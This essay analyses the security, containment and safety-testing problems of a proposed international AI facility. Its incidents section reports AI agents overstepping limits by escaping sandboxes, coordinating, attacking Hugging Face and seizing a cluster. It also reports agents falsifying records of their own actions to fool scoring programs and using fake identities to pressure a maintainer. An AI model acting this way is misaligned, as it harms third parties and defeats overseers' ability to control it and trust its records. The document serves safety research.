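The public knew very little about the Manhattan Project until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, but the Soviet government knew far more. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on secrets from Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb, tested in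 August 1949, closely copied the American design.

The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from a hostile state, so it is a poor precedent for doing so. The figure of 130,000 people is also misleading. A few people with good access did the damage, while most of the others were building or running factories and had little to give away because they did not know what the work was for.

Compartments work well for the first group but badly for the second. At Los Alamos, the scientific director J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists discuss problems across teams, because the work went faster that way. MAGIC's researchers would probably want the same, because it is hard to judge whether a model is safe when you can see only a small part of how it was trained.

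A government would also gain more from theft today than it did in 1945. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium before it could use the stolen bomb design. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to run it for a thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

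### An international staff

Fuchs came to America with a group of British scientists, and American officials relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. The Island would have this problem with every member state. A thorough background check needs police files, tax records and interviews with neighbours, and a physicist's home government controls most of these. The Chinese or American government, for example, could vouch for a physicist it was sending to spy.

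The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk even in an ordinary company. As early as SL3, RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Some experts thought the total number of people with access should be in the low tens. MAGIC would be open to every state, so most members would have no citizen among the 20 people allowed to copy the weights.

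Some standard precautions would also make little sense in an international laboratory. The Task Force's scheme requires staff above a certain level to report foreign contacts, and those higher up to give notice of travel, but staff at the facility would work with foreign colleagues every day. RAND's list of attacks includes extortion as well as bribery. A government could threaten a scientist's parents living in its country, and bodyguards at the facility could not protect them.

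The security team would be hard to recruit too. At SL4, RAND recommends at least ten people with direct experience of state-level hacking, in attack and defence. At SL5, a dedicated team would also search for software flaws that nobody has reported. Intelligence agencies employ such people, but the agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. If an American expert revealed one to protect the Island, Chinese colleagues would learn about it, and the agency at home could lose a way into Chinese systems. Both countries would therefore have a reason to hold back their best people or knowledge.

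A mixed staff has one security advantage. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for critical operations on the weights. If those two people answered to rival governments, a spy agency would find it much harder to recruit both, so copying the weights would probably be more difficult than in a purely national laboratory. Ideas would still be easier to steal than weights, because one person can remember them and pass them on without a second person's approval.

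Hausenloy and colleagues accept that including more countries may reduce security. They suggest letting many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. That would reduce the number of potential spies, but most members would have to trust work they could not see.

### The site, its power and its chips

Hausenloy and colleagues chose Singapore as their example because of its technical expertise, technocratic government, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. A neutral host has some security value. RAND mostly considers theft by foreign states, but warns that a laboratory is much harder to protect if the host country's intelligence services use their powers against it. Singapore would have less reason to do that than either superpower. But any host controls the roads, the airport and the electricity supply. RAND's list of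 attacks also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and a small country could not defend the facility against a large one.

Electricity might rule Singapore out anyway. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the biggest operational AI data centre in its September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, at about 946 megawatts. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority put the total capacity of the country's data centres at just over 1,400 megawatts in 2024. An Island as big as Colossus 2 would add about two-thirds to that total.

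The facility might not have to be that big, because with no lawful rivals it could work more slowly. MAGIC would start with models at the level of GPT-4. At the training speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 would need up to 7 megawatts, plus more for cooling and other equipment. Singapore could easily supply that. However, Hogarth's experts would probably want as much computing power as they could get.

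A smaller site would also be easier to protect. At eight chips per server, 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers, which a large team could plausibly inspect every week. A site with 500,000 chips would have 62,500 servers, and inspecting them all weekly would be close to running a manufacturing operation.

Nearly any host would have to import the chips, so the countries that make them could refuse to deliver more or tamper with them before delivery. American export controls already cover the most advanced AI chips, so the United States could slow the Island down without voting against it.

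Tampering is harder to rule out. Thiergart and colleagues would test the security features on a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, but a sample can miss a few altered chips. They also say buyers have to ask for these features while the chip is being designed, years before delivery. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection of data in memory still depends partly on the host computer's processor, and Nvidia's security model excludes physical attacks.

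RAND proposes that national security agencies recommend a short list of trusted suppliers. This is sensible advice for an American laboratory, but if the United States and China shared the Island, each government would suspect the other's list. Inspectors from both countries could examine the chip designs together, although this would reveal chip companies' most valuable secrets to the governments of their foreign competitors.

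### Sabotage

Unlike a thief, who needs the facility to keep running until the copy is complete, a saboteur only needs to stop it. A state outside the agreement would have a strong motive for sabotage, because its rivals would be building a God-like system while threatening to punish it for building its own. The MIRI draft treaty allows military strikes on hardware as a last resort against a dangerous AI project, and a non-member could easily see the Island as such a project.

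An air gap might not prevent this. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. RAND lists the Iranian nuclear programme among the well-defended targets that attackers have breached.

A patient attacker could corrupt the training data or the software that tests the model, so that a dangerous system appeared safe. This would be harder to notice than broken machines, and the ban would leave no other lawful laboratory at the same level to repeat the experiment and find the error.

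A physical attack would be simpler, because a large data centre depends on power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. An attacker could cut its power without getting past the guards. All lawful work on God-like AI would happen there, so one successful strike would stop that work, while any secret projects carried on.

MAGIC's looser version, with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, would survive the loss of one site, but each additional site is another place to break into. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure the long-distance links between the sites against a capable state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each line. If no one can, staff would have to carry large files between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

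The better compromise is probably to train at one site and keep an encrypted backup of the weights in another country. Member states could divide the keys between them so that no single government could open the backup. An attack might still delay the project by a year or more while it replaced its chips, but the project would not have to start again.

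## Keeping the AI inside an isolated site

The Island would need containment to protect people from the system inside it, in addition to the guards, vetting and limits on outgoing data that protect the facility from people. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines containment as preventing an AGI from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while keeping what testers observe about it accurate. A system that altered its own test records would defeat the Island's purpose even if it stayed in the building, because people would use those records to decide whether it could leave.

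Security and containment can also fail together. Hogarth admitted that the Island "may sound like Jurassic Park", the story of a zoo of cloned dinosaurs on a remote island. In the film, the dinosaurs get loose because an employee switches off the security system to steal embryos. A spy who hid a transmitter in Hogarth's facility to steal the AI's weights would similarly give the AI a connection to the outside world.

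### What an air gap does and does not do

AI laboratories usually test their models in sandboxes, where software stops a program from using any network connection its machine may well have. A sandbox is only as reliable as the code that enforces it, and advanced models are now very good at finding mistakes in code. With an air gap, no cable or radio link leads out of the building, so a program cannot send a message to an outside computer, however many software flaws it finds.

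The system is useful only if people read its output. Those people can leave the building, make phone calls and change the rules, so a system that could influence them could affect the outside world without a network connection.

Staff would also carry results out of the facility. In Russell's story about the oceans, the harm comes from a catalyst that people make on the AI's advice, not from the AI escaping, so an air gap around the computer would not have prevented it.

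The gap has to exist in the finished site as well as on the plans. Contractors installing equipment and engineers repairing it can connect something by mistake. An inspector might correctly certify that the site is isolated, and a technician might then break that isolation during a repair a month later.

### Use against isolation

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). People can learn from the system only if information gets out, and any information that gets out gives the system a way to affect the world. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) illustrates the same dilemma with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Shutting a superintelligence in one would mean giving up its benefits, but limiting it to a minimal channel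 of communication could not fully guarantee safety.

In practice this is a matter of degree. The more people use the system's output, the less isolated it is.

| Use of the system | What gets out | What still protects the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reads the output | Nothing | Everything, but the facility is useless |
| Staff ask yes-or-no questions | One bit per answer | The staff's judgement, and the little that each answer can convey |
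| Staff read reports | Text and ideas | The staff's judgement |
| Members use its designs for drugs, machines or software | Things that act in the world | Whatever checks people make before building or running them |
| Customers use the system off-island | The system itself, or a connection to it | The safety test it passed before leaving |

Even the arrangement in the second row gives less protection than it appears to. One yes-or-no answer chooses between two options, but 20 of them can pick one out of about a million (2^20 is 1,048,576). A government that relied on the system for a long series of small decisions could end up with a policy the system had largely chosen.

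MAGIC would move down this table over time. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific breakthroughs from narrow systems, such as medical treatments, and would have each one verified as safe before release. If general-purpose systems later proved safe enough, member states could deploy them across the economy. The air gap would then isolate only the next model in development.

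Checking results is sensible, but some are much easier to check than others. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, even if no human could have found it. A new drug needs years of trials, and a large program may contain flaws that its reviewers miss. The Island's most valuable results would be ones that nobody outside could have invented, and those would often be the hardest for its reviewers to judge.

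### The AI box

In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that a human gatekeeper could not be relied on to keep a superintelligence in a "box", a sealed computer with only a text screen. He was responding to people who thought they could simply refuse to let it out. If another human could persuade the gatekeeper to release it, he reasoned, a much more intelligent machine surely could too. He added that someone's failure to imagine a persuasive argument does not show that none exists.

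Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI himself in typed conversations of at least two hours with five volunteers who were confident that they would never open the box. By his account, he persuaded three of them to let him out. He never published what he had said. The games show that some confident people give way to an ordinary human under artificial conditions, but five volunteers are too few to show how often trained staff would do so. The volunteers also knew that no real AI would get out.

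In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a more careful version, the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous, since its answers can affect the world even if it has no hands or network connection.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) makes two deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the Oracle gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and at least one of the answers it could give would eventually lead to its release. On those assumptions, better physical security does not help, so the designer has to limit the answers. One way is to make the Oracle choose from a short list that people have written in advance. This would work for choosing between known treatments for a disease, but not for inventing a new one, which is the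 kind of work the Island is meant to do.

Another idea is to encrypt the AI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a way to run a neural network in encrypted form, so that its predictions and actions are also encrypted. An operator with the key decides which of them to decrypt. That might stop undecrypted output from doing harm, but the operator still has to read some output, which can influence him.

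Alfonseca and colleagues also argue mathematically that no checker can always determine correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any ordinary program ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs the ordinary one and, if it finishes, does something harmful. The checker would classify the new program as harmful if and only if the ordinary one finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so the checker cannot exist.

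The proof is correct, but it is less relevant to the Island than it seems because, as Yampolskiy points out in *On Controllability of AI*, it covers only arbitrary programs. A facility would have to judge particular systems, and it could refuse to run any that it did not understand. An air gap also does not depend on predicting what a program will do.

The better reply to Yudkowsky is that imperfect containment can still be useful. Babcock and colleagues argue that less burdensome forms of containment could still reduce the risks of developing AGI. They also want researchers to build the tools early and test them on weaker systems, so that they don't have to get everything right the first time. A box that could not hold a superintelligence forever might hold its less capable predecessors for years, and could stop an accident from spreading during that time.

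How long containment is likely to last depends on the annual chance of a serious breach. If that chance were 1%, the Island would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. At 5%, the chance would be about 60%, and at 10%, about 35%. Nobody knows the real rate, and it would probably rise as the systems became more capable. MAGIC's cautious start therefore suits containment much better than Hogarth's plan does.

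### The incidents of 2026

For two decades, the debate about containing AI was mostly about hypothetical systems. Then, in the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents (models that work through a task by themselves over many steps) had acted against real targets outside the tests they were undergoing.

The largest incident began while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated the incident and published their findings as Redwood Research's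 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators had six days on site. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI confirms that the agents got around its controls and calls the incident a "warning shot".

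Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The company found no sign that any model had deliberately tried to escape.

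The third report came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that Hogarth chairs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This was not an escape, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI's investigation found that the actions caused no real-world harm.

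The two rates measure different things. Anthropic searched a large archive for breaches of real systems and found them in six runs, about one in 23,500. AISI counted every unsanctioned action in one difficult exercise and found them in ten runs, or one in 12. The AISI results also differed by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in a single run. Even the lower rate would be a problem for a busy laboratory, because 1,000 runs a day would produce an incident every three or four weeks.

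None of the three incidents involved a physically air-gapped site. OpenAI's sandboxes were virtual computers in the cloud, and their isolation failed in software. Anthropic's isolation failed because people set it up wrongly, and AISI had not tried to cut the internet connection. The incidents are strong evidence against relying on a sandbox to contain a capable system, but much weaker evidence about whether a building with no internet connection could contain one.

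An air gap would have stopped the agents from attacking Hugging Face over a network, but it would not have stopped them from communicating with one another inside OpenAI's systems, where they later gained full administrative control of a research cluster. At the Island, agents with that level of control could interfere with the machines meant to test them.

Redwood Research found that at least 20% of the OpenAI agents in its dataset had shown a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. In the cases it saw, the intended target of the deception was an automated scoring program, not the staff. Still, an inspector at the Island would have to rely on records like these.

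The agents in 2026 also crossed boundaries for a more ordinary reason than the imaginary AI in Yudkowsky's AI box argument, whose goal is to escape. They were trying to complete their assigned tasks, and the answer seemed to be on the other side. Containment therefore has to work even for systems that aren't trying to escape.

Difficult tasks made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind its incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. AISI also found that some of its tasks had wrongly appeared impossible to the agents, though a few agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. This is a concern for the Island, where most of the work would be on unsolved problems.

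Anthropic's newest model, an internal research version, stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, whereas the older Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic says this may be part of a trend towards better behaviour but warns that three isolated cases cannot establish one. AISI concludes that designers should build containment that works even if the model tests its limits.

### The people who read the output

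Yudkowsky's games did not show how persuasive a real AI would be, but there is now much better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the authors work at AISI, the University of Oxford or both. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again.

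The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

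Next, 43 of the debaters came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them, but the gap was still 4.1 points. The AI normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

So the Island could weaken the system's influence by limiting how much its staff read and how fast. But the slowed-down AI in the study was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a God-like system might need far fewer words to persuade people than the study's models did.

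The data limits that protect the weights would not keep the AI inside. Even RAND's example cap, 5% of the weights a year, allows about 260 words a second. The slowed-down AI averaged 55 words every 92 seconds, or 0.6 a second, so a connection slow enough to make theft take years could carry more than 400 such conversations at once.

Expertise might give the staff only limited protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. Staff at the Island could check facts, which participants had little chance to do in a 14-minute conversation, but many of the system's claims would be about things nobody else understood.

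The comparison has limits. The participants were paid volunteers discussing subjects like public policy, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a machine. An overseer would know he was talking to one, would have written rules, and could lose his job for breaking them. Getting someone to change a rating on a scale is also very different from getting him to open a secure facility.

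In AISI's incident, one agent created fake identities and used them to press a volunteer software maintainer to approve malicious code. He became suspicious and refused. This shows that persuasion can fail against someone with a clear rule and a reason to be careful. But it doesn't prove that people make reliable guards, since AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

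Staff rotation might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Most of the system's influence on overseers would probably fade after they moved to other work. Overseers who stayed would talk to it every day, and nobody has yet measured whether repeated conversations have a larger or more lasting effect.

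Requiring two people to approve every important decision works well against thieves but would be weaker against the AI, because two overseers who read the same report could both find it convincing. They would be more independent if each saw different evidence, or if one of them never read the AI's arguments.

### Escapes from biological laboratories

Hogarth used gain-of-function research as his model for regulating God-like AI. Most of the binding rules on this research are national, although he described it as subject to strict international regulation. The United States stopped funding some of it between 2014 and 2017, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. Biologists have decades of experience containing dangerous pathogens, so their record is a fair test of his analogy.

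SARS, the respiratory disease that killed nearly 800 people in the epidemic of 2002 and 2003, has escaped from laboratories several times. A few weeks after the epidemic ended, a doctoral student in Singapore caught the virus in a laboratory where he was studying a different one. In December 2003, a military researcher in Taipei caught it while cleaning up a spill in a laboratory of the highest biosafety level, then flew to a conference in Singapore before falling ill. Neither infected anyone else.

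In the spring of 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS separately. The resulting outbreak reached nine people and killed the mother of one of the researchers. Investigators concluded that staff had moved virus from a high-security laboratory to an ordinary one, wrongly believing they had made it harmless. The Island would face the same danger with every result it released, because its staff could mistake a dangerous result for a safe one.

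A 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain resembles Anthropic's misunderstanding with its testing partner. The virus infected cattle near Pirbright in Surrey, where a public institute and a private vaccine company shared a site. Investigators found that it had probably leaked from old drains. The two organisations and the government had known for years that the pipes needed replacing, but had not agreed on who should pay. An Island with a host country, dozens of member states and many contractors would have many opportunities for similar disputes.

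Governments also hide accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992. An international staff would help, since it is much harder to hide an accident from colleagues who report to other governments.

The containment of smallpox offers the best support for Hogarth's proposal. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. The World Health Organization then persuaded countries to destroy their stocks or transfer them to two approved laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. These laboratories are the closest thing biology has to an Island, and neither has had a known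 escape since.

But those laboratories keep smallpox safe partly by doing relatively little with it, and a World Health Organization committee reviews their research proposals. The Island, by contrast, would run its most dangerous systems all day. The laboratories also didn't hold all the remaining stocks. In 2014, workers clearing out a storage room near Washington found vials of smallpox forgotten since the 1950s.

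A virus may also be easier to contain than an AI, because it does not look for a way out. SARS makes people ill within days, and health officials ended the Beijing outbreak by tracing and isolating the patients' contacts. An escaped AI might go unnoticed. A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised activity in late May 2026, but the company did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models breached had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them. But a God-like system would probably need a lot of chips to run, so the registers used to enforce the ban could also help investigators find an escaped copy, unless it could run on clusters too small to be registered.

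## The research programme and the "provably safe" test

Containment would give the Island's researchers time, which they would have to use to learn how to build a system that people could safely release. Hogarth's essay calls for much more work on alignment, but its passage on the Island describes no method for that work. The MAGIC proposal at least specifies the order in which the work should be done.

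### Rebuilding what already exists

Hausenloy and colleagues propose starting with experiments on the largest models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They object to the usual way of building such models, in which a company trains a huge network and then finds out what it can do. Nobody can follow the network's internal calculations, so the limits of its abilities are unknown. MAGIC would try to match these models' abilities with designs that are interpretable, so that researchers can see how the system arrives at an answer, and bounded, so that they know beforehand what it cannot do.

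MAGIC would try anything more capable only after it had proved such a design safe, and it would stop whenever a proof failed. This order is sensible, since people can practise on a system whose dangers they roughly know. But MAGIC could easily get stuck on the first step. Hausenloy and colleagues mention two candidate designs. Cognitive Emulation, Conjecture's idea, limits a system by making it solve problems in a human-like way. The Open Agency model separates the part that predicts the world from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs, and that neither could compete with a black box that had more computing power. They also point out that humans are already an example of human-level systems that don't cause extinction. That is a fair reason to think safe human-level AI is possible, but Hogarth was worried about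 systems far above that level.

The starting point has also moved. A facility that opened in late 2026 and started with the largest current models would be working with the kind that attacked Hugging Face. It could go back to GPT-4's level instead, but it might then spend years on a system weaker than ones anyone can download for free.

MAGIC's plan to expand "slowly" also needs a way to measure each step. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed one. They want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. This is close to MAGIC's sequence, but many companies would follow it at once, and they would have to show adequate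 safeguards rather than the proof of safety that MAGIC requires.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as the main yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from letting a model reason in steps. A single facility would not need to compare its figures with rivals', but its models' capabilities could still grow much more than the change in perplexity suggested.

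### One laboratory or several

Central control could slow the research it is meant to protect. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. Suppose that ten approaches to alignment each have a 10% chance of working within a decade, independently of one another. Trying all ten gives a 65% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9^10), compared with 10% for a laboratory that tries only one. One facility could house ten teams, but they would share a director, a budget and probably a view of which ideas are worth pursuing.

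In the fallback version of MAGIC, fewer than ten coordinated laboratories would each choose their own scientific direction. Some versions would also include a "compute bank", which would let people elsewhere use MAGIC's computers remotely. That would help with work on small models, but a computer that outsiders can reach is outside the air gap, so they could not use it to study the most dangerous systems, which are the ones they most need to understand.

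The network seems clearly better than the single site for alignment research. The security objection to it is weakest at the start, because nobody would bother to steal a model at GPT-4's level today. MAGIC could begin as several laboratories and move to one site once it had something worth stealing, although by then the laboratories might not want to merge.

### What a proof of safety contains

Taken literally, "provably safe" means that somebody has a mathematical proof that the system is safe. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that produces such proofs for computer systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how it might work for AI. The approach has three parts: a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable), a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings)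 and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification in that model.

A lift is a simple example. The specification is that the car never moves while a door is open. The world model describes how the motor, the doors and the sensors behave. The verifier checks a proof that the control software meets the specification for every possible sequence of button presses, whereas a tester could try only some of them.

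Dalrymple and colleagues would accept either an absolute guarantee or a reliable upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing by hand at level 1, and want one of the top three levels for a strong guarantee.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which would be extremely useful on the Island. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, note that a program of about 300 lines can check any proof written for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics. People could therefore use an untrusted AI to find a proof and rely only on the checker, because a correct checker would not accept a proof of a false theorem.

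They would use AI to discover useful methods, turn those methods into ordinary code, and attach a proof to the code. Humans, with help from AI, would still write the specification. Eventually, chips everywhere would run only programs that had such a proof, which would achieve much of what Hogarth's ban is meant to achieve.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that provable systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. If they are right, the Island would release a conventional program that a God-like AI had helped to write. The God-like AI itself would never pass the test and would have to stay on the Island permanently, whereas Hogarth's rule assumes that it could be sold.

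### What people have proved so far

The standard example of a verified system is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its main proof, completed in 2009, took around 20 person-years. Even that proof assumes that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips they run on.

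Results about neural networks are much more modest. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives as a toy example a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

Finding proofs has advanced fastest. Tegmark and Omohundro report that one AI system proved 56.5% of MetaMath's theorems in 2020 and another proved 82.6% in 2022, and AI provers have become far better since. That could cut the time needed for something like seL4 from years to days. But a fast prover needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has one for a general-purpose model.

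The leading companies do not claim to have such proofs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and security while training a model.

### The undecidability argument

Some critics think the test, taken literally, is mathematically impossible. The computability argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, discussed earlier, applies more directly to a release test than to containment, because a release test is meant to determine whether a program will do harm. A perfect test for harm could also be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved that no general method can do that.

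Turing's part of the argument shows that no procedure can always tell correctly whether a program eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. If the prediction is "stops", the program runs forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", it stops, so the procedure is wrong either way.

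Rice's theorem, a more general result, rules out a general test for nearly every question about what programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that whether a program is superintelligent is one of those questions, so no general test for God-like AI can exist either.

The reply is that a release test does not have to be right about every program. It can give two answers, "proved safe" and "not proved", and every unproved system can be kept inside the facility. Such a test would hold back some harmless systems, but the Island proposal already allows for that. Researchers could also design systems from the start so that a proof is possible, as seL4's developers did.

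One of the paper's own examples supports this reply. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many marks as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers. Alfonseca and colleagues noted in 2016 that about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof. They could do this because they only needed answers about particular programs. But the difficulty grows quickly, and whether some six-state programs ever stop depends on unsolved problems in number theory.

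The paper anticipates the reply, arguing that verification works only for narrow programs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because seL4 is written in C, a general-purpose language. The point about input is much stronger, and it does not depend on Turing's result.

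### Harm and the physical world

A proof can only be as good as its specification. In Russell's story about the oceans, the UN specified that the by-products had to be non-toxic and harmless to fish. A verifier would have correctly found that the catalyst met those conditions, and everyone would still have suffocated because the specification was inadequate.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem at length. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone has to work out what it believes, which is difficult because its internal workings are opaque.

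Another option is to replace harm with something easier to measure, such as hospital admissions. This often works until a system starts optimising for the measure, which may then stop tracking harm (Goodhart's law). A capable AI might reduce admissions by making hospitals harder to reach. More capable systems therefore need more accurate specifications, and the Island is meant for the most capable systems.

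Even a perfect specification would need a world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land. Dickson cites a failure rate of about 50% for past Mars missions, with software accounting for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

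Biology is much harder than landing on Mars. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, describes such proofs as requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

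Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They say it does not have to predict what people will do, because the verifier can require the system to be safe across many possible human actions. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible. I would not give this last argument much weight in a release decision, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read.

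Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.9% for a thousand steps but only about 37% for a million.

Narrow guarantees look much more achievable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain listed pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. The Island could use all of these in its own locks and laboratories, which would make the facility safer but would not show that its AI was safe to sell.

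Other industries operate without Hogarth's "provably safe" standard. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers learned to make collapse rare and to estimate how rare it was, without ever proving that a bridge could not fall down. The Island could aim to do the same for superintelligence.

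### How many clean tests are enough

The simplest way to estimate a system's failure rate is to run it many times and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%. This requires pn to be at least about 3, so they need about 3/p trials without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

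| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 trials a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 23,500 (the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's records) | 70,500 | 7 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 820 years |

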